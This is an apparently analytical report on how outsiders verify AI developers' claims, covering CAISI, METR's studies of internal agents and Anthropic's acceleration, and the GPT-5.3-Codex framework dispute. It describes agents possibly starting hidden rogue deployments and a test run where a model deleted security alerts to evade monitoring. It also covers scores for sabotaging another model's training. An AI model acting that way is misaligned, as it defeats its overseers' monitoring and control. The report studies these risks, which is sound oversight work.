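In its May announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. At least five had led to public reports by then: two on the joint tests of 2024 (o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three later CAISI reports, all on Chinese models (several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that December, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026). That is about one in eight if each report counts as one evaluation, but CAISI doesn't explain how it counts.

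The V4 report is the most useful of these for judging a developer's claims, because CAISI compared its own results with DeepSeek's. According to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields. These are six of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
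|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 scores within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first three and 14 to 17 points below it on the others. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so V4 is unlikely to have seen their tasks in training. That could explain part of the pattern, though V4 may also be worse at these kinds of tasks.

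To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is nearly the curve METR uses for time horizons, except that CAISI infers a task's difficulty from which models solve it, while METR uses how long the task takes people. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a chance of about 75%. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, and gives it a chance of about 93%.

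To check that it was running the model correctly, CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so at least one of DeepSeek's numbers was right. But DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks misled readers by making V4 look more advanced than it did on a broader set. Rerunning DeepSeek's tests would not have revealed this.

The report also has weaknesses. CAISI got the right score on science questions, but that doesn't show it brought out V4's full ability on long tasks, where it used a simple standard agent and capped the number of tokens. It ran only some of the hacking tasks and used its statistical model to estimate V4's results on the rest. CAISI also has an interest in finding a Chinese model weak, because it is a US agency with a duty to promote American technology. Its best defense against a charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

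CAISI has published nothing similar about an American developer's claims since 2024. The V4 report gives independent scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but only for comparison. CAISI warns that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets, so a gap between its figure and a company's would be weak evidence of misreporting. The report's nine benchmarks include none of the four that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5's self-improvement rating, so it cannot be used to check those results.

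### The case for confidential testing

A government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. Someone judging whether a model's answer would help a weapons program may need classified knowledge, and explaining the judgment could reveal that knowledge. Staff from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed o1's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Developers may also be more candid, and more willing to hand over a model without safeguards, if a newly found flaw stays private until they have fixed it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says her company's agreement covers work on its safeguards as well as tests of its models.

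Secrecy also protects the tests. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, worked with the center on a 600-question chemistry benchmark released in October 2026. Scale AI's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

Outsiders cannot use a confidential result to check a system card. If CAISI found that a model was much better at AI research than its developer had reported, the developer might correct the card. If it didn't, readers would see only that the government had tested the model, and they might take this as approval.

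The arguments for keeping autonomy results secret are fairly weak. A score for speeding up a training program doesn't give an attacker instructions, and a model's general abilities are largely public once it is on sale. CAISI has already published PortBench scores while keeping the tasks private. It could do the same for a test of AI research, and state which version of the model it tested and whether its findings conflicted with the developer's. Commercial secrets would be a bigger obstacle for models that a company uses only internally.

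The value of confidential testing also depends on officials acting on the results. The government can intervene, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department made Anthropic end foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its strongest models at the time. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision. The article also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

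### Changes since May 2026

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Its internal testing continued, and its Kimi K3 assessment still came out on July 23. That month the center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job. His predecessor had lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. On August 3 the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework is aimed at hacking, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so it may not help check claims about automated research. The Information's *Trump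 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit sued for the records and the administration declined to hand over key documents. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that officials could now alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

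Congress has considered giving the center a firmer legal basis. Transformer reported in July that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more authority. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further by authorizing $100 million and having the center license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The sponsors had not introduced the draft by July, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state laws.

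## Assessments from inside the companies

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the government tests in Britain and the United States examined models that developers had released or were about to release. By the time such a test begins, the developer's researchers may have been using the model for weeks, and they may have a stronger one that the company has no plans to sell. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

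This gap is serious for autonomy because a model can speed up AI research without ever having a customer. It needs only access to the developer's code and computers, which it gets before any customer can use it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), that the developer can also run its models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford. The pace of a company's research depends on its staff, its computers and all its models together, so testing one model can't measure it. In 2026 METR made two assessments that relied on companies' internal data instead.

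### Four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be for the company to shut one down.

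Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. The questionnaire that OpenAI later updated for the Sol test came from this project. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

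Of the companies' claims, METR was best able to check those about capability, because it had access to the models. According to its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR tested them on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

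METR concluded that agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies and, when progress was easy to verify, could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. METR therefore thought the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

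The finding that agents could do weeks of engineering is better supported than the finding that they couldn't hide from an investigation, because METR watched agents do comparable engineering work. The second finding depends on agents' failures, and an agent can fail because the tester used poor prompts or because it wasn't trying. METR partly addressed this by looking for evidence that would be expected if agents were more capable, such as real incidents, and found none.

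Other answers are much harder to test. Running a model doesn't show how many agents a company uses or what its researchers do with them. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Reasoning trained that way might look just as candid. METR had better evidence for a related claim, that the most capable models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies gave it information about the models' architecture, and METR measured how well models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

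### Redactions and silent exits

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was a better arrangement than in the Sol test a month later. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

The companies had the right to redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. In its summary statement, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR decided what counted as important, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. Readers can trust the statement about as much as they trust METR's judgment, though it is still more useful than no statement at all.

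A company could also withdraw from the project at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. If a fifth company had given alarming answers and then withdrawn, the published report would look the same, and its conclusion would seem to describe the industry better than it did. METR's home page lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the report, as a company it has worked with to pilot risk assessments. That may well refer to other work, and nothing suggests that Amazon withdrew from this project, but readers cannot check.

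METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. One reader commented below METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for a voluntary scheme. Without comparisons, a conclusion about all four companies would tend to hide whether one company's agents were much more capable than the others'.

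### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's second assessment examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether a shortage of something like data or computing power would soon slow progress down.

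Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, measures of how efficient its training methods had become, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and met often with the two researchers it considered best informed about measuring acceleration. Interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic occasionally withheld data for the same reason. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

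Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The scores METR analyzed were therefore Anthropic's own.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score that Epoch AI designed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the index combines results from many benchmarks, using the method from school testing that CAISI applied to DeepSeek V4. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable to those in Epoch's public index because the two share so few results.

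To detect acceleration, analysts fit two lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date *t*₀ and one after it. If the lines meet at *t*₀, they are

score = *a* + *b*(*t* − *t*₀)  before *t*₀

score = *a* + *rb*(*t* − *t*₀)  after *t*₀

Here *a* is the score at *t*₀, *b* is the old rate of progress and *r* is the ratio of the new rate to the old one. METR estimated *r* at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with October 2025 as the dividing date. At 1.9, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did before, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval.

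If all of Anthropic's scores were ten points too high, both lines would move up and *r* would stay the same. An error that grew over time would change *r*, for example if Anthropic had put more effort into bringing out the full ability of its recent models than of its older ones. METR received sample tasks and figures on what Anthropic spent running agents on them. These should help to reveal such a change in effort, but rerunning the tests on old and new models would have been a stronger check.

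The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale, which matter more. The scale depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, which nobody observes directly. This assumption determines whether going from 60% to 70% on an easy benchmark is a bigger step than going from 5% to 15% on a hard one. When METR varied it, its estimates ran from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

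The ratio also depends on the old rate, its denominator. If the estimate of the old rate is 20% too low, a ratio of 1.9 should be about 1.5. METR takes this possibility seriously. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would make its recent improvement look larger, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

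### A divided team and the 80% estimate

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR writes that the team still disagreed considerably after seeing the evidence, but does not say how many people dissented or in which direction.

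METR had reason to be skeptical of a large speed-up. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress in AI has depended on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz reports that the team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That makes it somewhat less likely that METR found a large speed-up because it expected one.

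METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. One interviewee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

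METR's guess of 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to the share of research that AI does. If progress is now twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw "signs of life".

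These numbers are close to the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is a doubling of pace plausibly due in substantial part to automation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not one of the study's authors, wrote that on her reading the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's central estimate supports her reading, but its range of 1.3 to 3 leaves the question open. The study measures benchmark progress on tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work.

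METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR's table of the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

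Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely and disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. These terms were better than OpenAI's for the Sol test, which let the company block some conclusions. But readers can see only the benchmark analysis, which by itself is consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9. They must take METR's word that the rest of the evidence points to about two. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

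The hidden material might not settle the matter. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A second team might combine it differently, which is a reason to let more people see it.

The unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes that the public models' scores are compatible with that view, so an outsider using only those models could easily have reached it.

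### Anthropic's own figures and its reply

Anthropic had published estimates of the acceleration before METR did. The system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 at 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's other figures measure something else:

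| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster staff say they work with the best internal model (informal polls, October 2026) |
| 8 times | Code per developer in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the time before coding agents |
| 4 times | Median estimate by 130 staff of how much Mythos Preview raised their output (survey, March 2026) |
| 1.9 times | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate (METR) |

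The figures shrink as they get closer to what METR wanted to measure. Staff answered the October polls with emoji reactions in the company's Slack, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. Even so, 12 and 1.9 can both be right. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on a researcher's own work and four waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researcher's part 12 times faster, that part takes half a week and the whole project takes four and a half weeks, which is only 2.2 times faster. Some projects will also fail, however quickly people finish them.

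Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says an eightfold rise in the amount of code almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and thinks a survey's fourfold figure is also somewhat too high. It also found that in late 2025 Claude's code was somewhat worse than code written by its staff.

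In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated what eight times as much code implies about research output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If so, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under several standard economic models. In one common kind of model, output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher contributes, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Anyone can redo this calculation, unlike METR's November estimate, but it measures the output of researchers, not the progress of models.

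The clearest discrepancy is between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

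A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was not false on that indicator. But nobody can measure research speed to within 0.03, and the company's policy attaches consequences to a doubling. A reader would have taken the sentence to mean that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. According to Scripps News, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have found this by comparing public documents, because the more doubtful wording was only in the private version.

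In his reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions and said Anthropic was still weighing their pros and cons, according to ETV Bharat. He did not address METR's finding about the August report in that statement.

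### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

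Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take another view in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. AI could do a large share of the work while the overall rate stayed the same, if the remaining problems had become harder. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. And the lab's situation may have changed between October and late November. Still, the October statement gives the impression that AI was making little difference to the pace of research, which is the opposite of the impression the interview gives.

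No outsider appears to have checked either account. METR's autumn study covered only Anthropic. The Frontier Risk Report included Google, which gave METR information about its pace of progress, but the assessment ended in March.

An outside check would be especially useful here because both companies use an internal index of capability, and one shows steady progress while the other shows a near doubling. This may reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference in how they built their indexes. The choice of method could easily matter, since METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 using Anthropic's data alone. Someone with access to both sets of scores could apply the same method to each.

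### Evaluators with employee-like access

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He also proposed that they host "embedded evaluators who have employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", and named METR as a suitable evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported the idea of independent evaluators with such access.

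In METR's study of research speed, the evaluators mostly had to request data, and Anthropic decided case by case what to provide. Someone with an employee's access could look through internal documents and discussions without knowing in advance what to ask for. For example, an embedded evaluator might have been able to read the original follow-up messages from Anthropic's staff survey, where METR saw only summaries.

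Anthropic has put part of the proposal into practice. It announced an eight-week agreement that gives METR access to employees and internal transcripts, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Brinsa also cites an October 15 Reuters story on Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-level access to its models. McCandlish says the study of research speed is separate from this program and began well before it. METR staff had already worked inside companies, including on a three-week project at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety organization, to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents.

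Eight weeks is less time than METR had for its study of research speed, and a company could postpone awkward work until a temporary placement ends. The arrangement is also voluntary, and Altman's support for the idea did not by itself give any evaluator access to OpenAI.

METR's November study showed that outsiders need more than access. METR saw more of Anthropic's data than it had expected to, but the public saw little of it. An embedded evaluator who finds that a published claim is false helps the public only if the evaluator is free to tell them. Working alongside a company's staff for weeks can also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them, or interested in joining them.

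METR disclosed that a member of the team studying Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Around the time of Amodei's proposal, the Substack author Kevin Bass accused METR of a financial conflict of interest in a long post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that money from Anthropic shareholders reaches METR through foundations, that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive, and that alarming stories about AI serve to raise the value of the shares. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported the accusations without evaluating them.

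Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, Forbes reported. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz confirms that his foundation holds Anthropic shares and says he gets no personal benefit from them.

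Amodei's sister Daniela, who also co-founded Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient Giving's founding partner, though the two are legally separate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the Anthropic shares did not go to his organization.

Bass may be right that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving support METR, but Protos provides no grant record showing this. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and Protos does not trace that money to either foundation or to Moskovitz. The grants Protos documents, $3.7 million from Coefficient Giving, went to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Protos also provides no evidence that any donor influenced a review.

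METR replies that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It is funded by donations and does not accept compensation from AI companies for its work. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not the charge of an indirect financial tie, because a donor who has never worked for Anthropic could still hold shares in it. METR could resolve much of that second charge by publishing what it knows of its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

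AI companies give METR free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the Anthropic study, METR used them mostly to analyze data. These gifts save METR money, and a company could stop providing them.

METR's published work gives some evidence against the charge of favoritism. METR found an inaccurate sentence in one Anthropic risk report, called the evidence on misalignment in the next report far from adequate, and said that the company had publicly understated its acceleration. The finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is less useful as a test of favoritism. It is worrying for safety, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast.

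METR's dependence on access to companies is better documented than any dependence on donors, because METR has described it. METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships affected the design of the project and its later decisions. In November it added that its willingness to criticize Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Funding from donors with no stake in AI would not remove this dependence, because companies would still decide who gets access.

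## Outside trackers and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

METR, CAISI and the AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Trackers don't need permission because they work from public documents. They list what a company has promised in its safety framework or in a public pledge, then check its system cards, reports and statements to see whether it kept those promises.

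The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has run two trackers of this kind. Its Seoul Tracker scored companies on publishing a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris, which many of them had pledged to do at the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Because that deadline has long passed, the scores are now a historical record. The group's Watchtower records changes to companies' published policies, which is useful because companies don't always announce such changes.

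Other projects rate companies' safety practices. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch used public information to score companies on their preparations for extreme risks. It replaced its scorecard with a new one in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. The index first appeared in December 2024 and came out twice in 2025, when no company did better than a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives percentage scores for how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risks, based mainly on the companies' published frameworks. In 2025 no company scored above 35%.

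A company's rating is different from its record of keeping promises. A company with a weak framework may get a poor rating but find the framework easy to follow.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its *Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch, an outsider with no access, compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and found that OpenAI had withdrawn a commitment to have its results checked. In the old version, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. In the new one, it promised independent evaluation only if it judged that a deployment warranted it, and only when this was available and feasible. AI Lab Watch said that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise and that the new one was "weaker but more honest".

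### The complaint

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Leaving the law aside, the argument needs four premises:

1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.
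2. GPT-5.3-Codex counts as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI was using the model in the way that triggers the requirement.
4. The safeguards were not in place.

OpenAI accepts the High rating. Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It wrote in the card that the rating activated the associated safeguards, although it could have argued that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger the framework's requirements.

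The premise about use is less certain. The complaint concerned a public release, but the framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". The card lists GPT-5.3-Codex among the models OpenAI had deployed internally but does not give the number of users. Large-scale use is a fair guess for a coding tool at a software company.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring did not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI came close to conceding that the safeguards were missing when it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

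OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards because the model lacked long-range autonomy. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

### What the framework required

The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that lists the risks and safeguards for each capability in separate columns. Under safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy.

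Long-range autonomy is mentioned in the neighboring column, on risks, where OpenAI warns that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. OpenAI reads this condition as applying to the safeguard too, because a model without that autonomy would not pose the risk the safeguard addresses. This reading has some support in the framework, under which staff choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways harm could occur.

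The critics' reading fits the wording of the requirement better. In the same list, OpenAI limited its misuse safeguards to external deployment, so it could have added a condition about autonomy to this requirement, but it didn't. The framework also includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in a safeguards report, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, rather than using it as a reason for not needing the safeguards at all.

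In another table, under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists as a "potential response" that it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. This adds to the confusion because the requirement could apply to every High model or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But there is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to escape the complaint. Ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch wrote in its commentary on the new framework that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It added in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that this was "not clear". AI Lab Watch was a harsh critic of OpenAI and had no reason to give it a loophole.

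The same footnote also weakens OpenAI's position. In the February card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, though the problem had been public since the previous spring. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. That seems right whichever reading is correct, because a company that explains its rule in the document announcing the model has, in effect, interpreted the rule after learning how it would apply.

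### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realize a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. Other autonomy evaluations are meant to measure something similar, so OpenAI's defense depended on an autonomy result.

OpenAI wrote that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, which are tests of something related. The only proxy it named was TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The card gives neither the model's TerminalBench score nor the score at which OpenAI would have considered it autonomous. The spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

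The rest of the card contains evidence for both sides. In Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

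One Cyber Range run resembled the danger described in the framework. The model had set off so many alerts that the exercise blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route, and the model failed the scenario once staff closed the route. Because the exercise called for an attack, the run shows that the model can defeat monitoring but is weak evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

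A pass in Cyber Range is also easier than it sounds, because the model needs only one success in 16 attempts. If it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

At 10% per attempt, the chance is 81%. So 12 passes don't show that the model can reliably run an attack by itself. But this gives OpenAI's position only limited support, because staff may run a widely used internal model many thousands of times, and a misaligned model might need to succeed only once.

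The best evidence for OpenAI's position came from Irregular, the outside security company. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other challenges, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it, so it probably does need direction.

Apollo Research tested the narrower skill of sabotaging another model's training when told to. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo's tasks were short, so the results don't establish whether the model is capable of long-range autonomy. But Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's defense was such an argument.

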